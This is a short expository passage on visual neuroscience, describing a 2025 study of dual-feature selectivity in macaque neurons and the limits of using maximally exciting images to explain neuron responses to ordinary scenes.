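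An image that maximises a neuron's activity also doesn't show what suppresses it. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2025) studied macaque neurons that respond in a graded way to most images, and searched for the most and least exciting images for each. If one pattern raises a neuron's firing and another suppresses it, the neuron's response to an ordinary scene depends on how much of each the scene contains. The study also used models of the neurons to rank more than a million naturalistic images, which gives evidence about responses between the two extremes.

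None of this matters much to someone who only wants to control a cell, because an image that reliably drives the recording site is enough. A researcher on the V4 experiment told MIT News that a model like theirs is already useful whether or not anyone understands how it works. But explaining what the site does when the animal looks around requires recordings with ordinary scenes.
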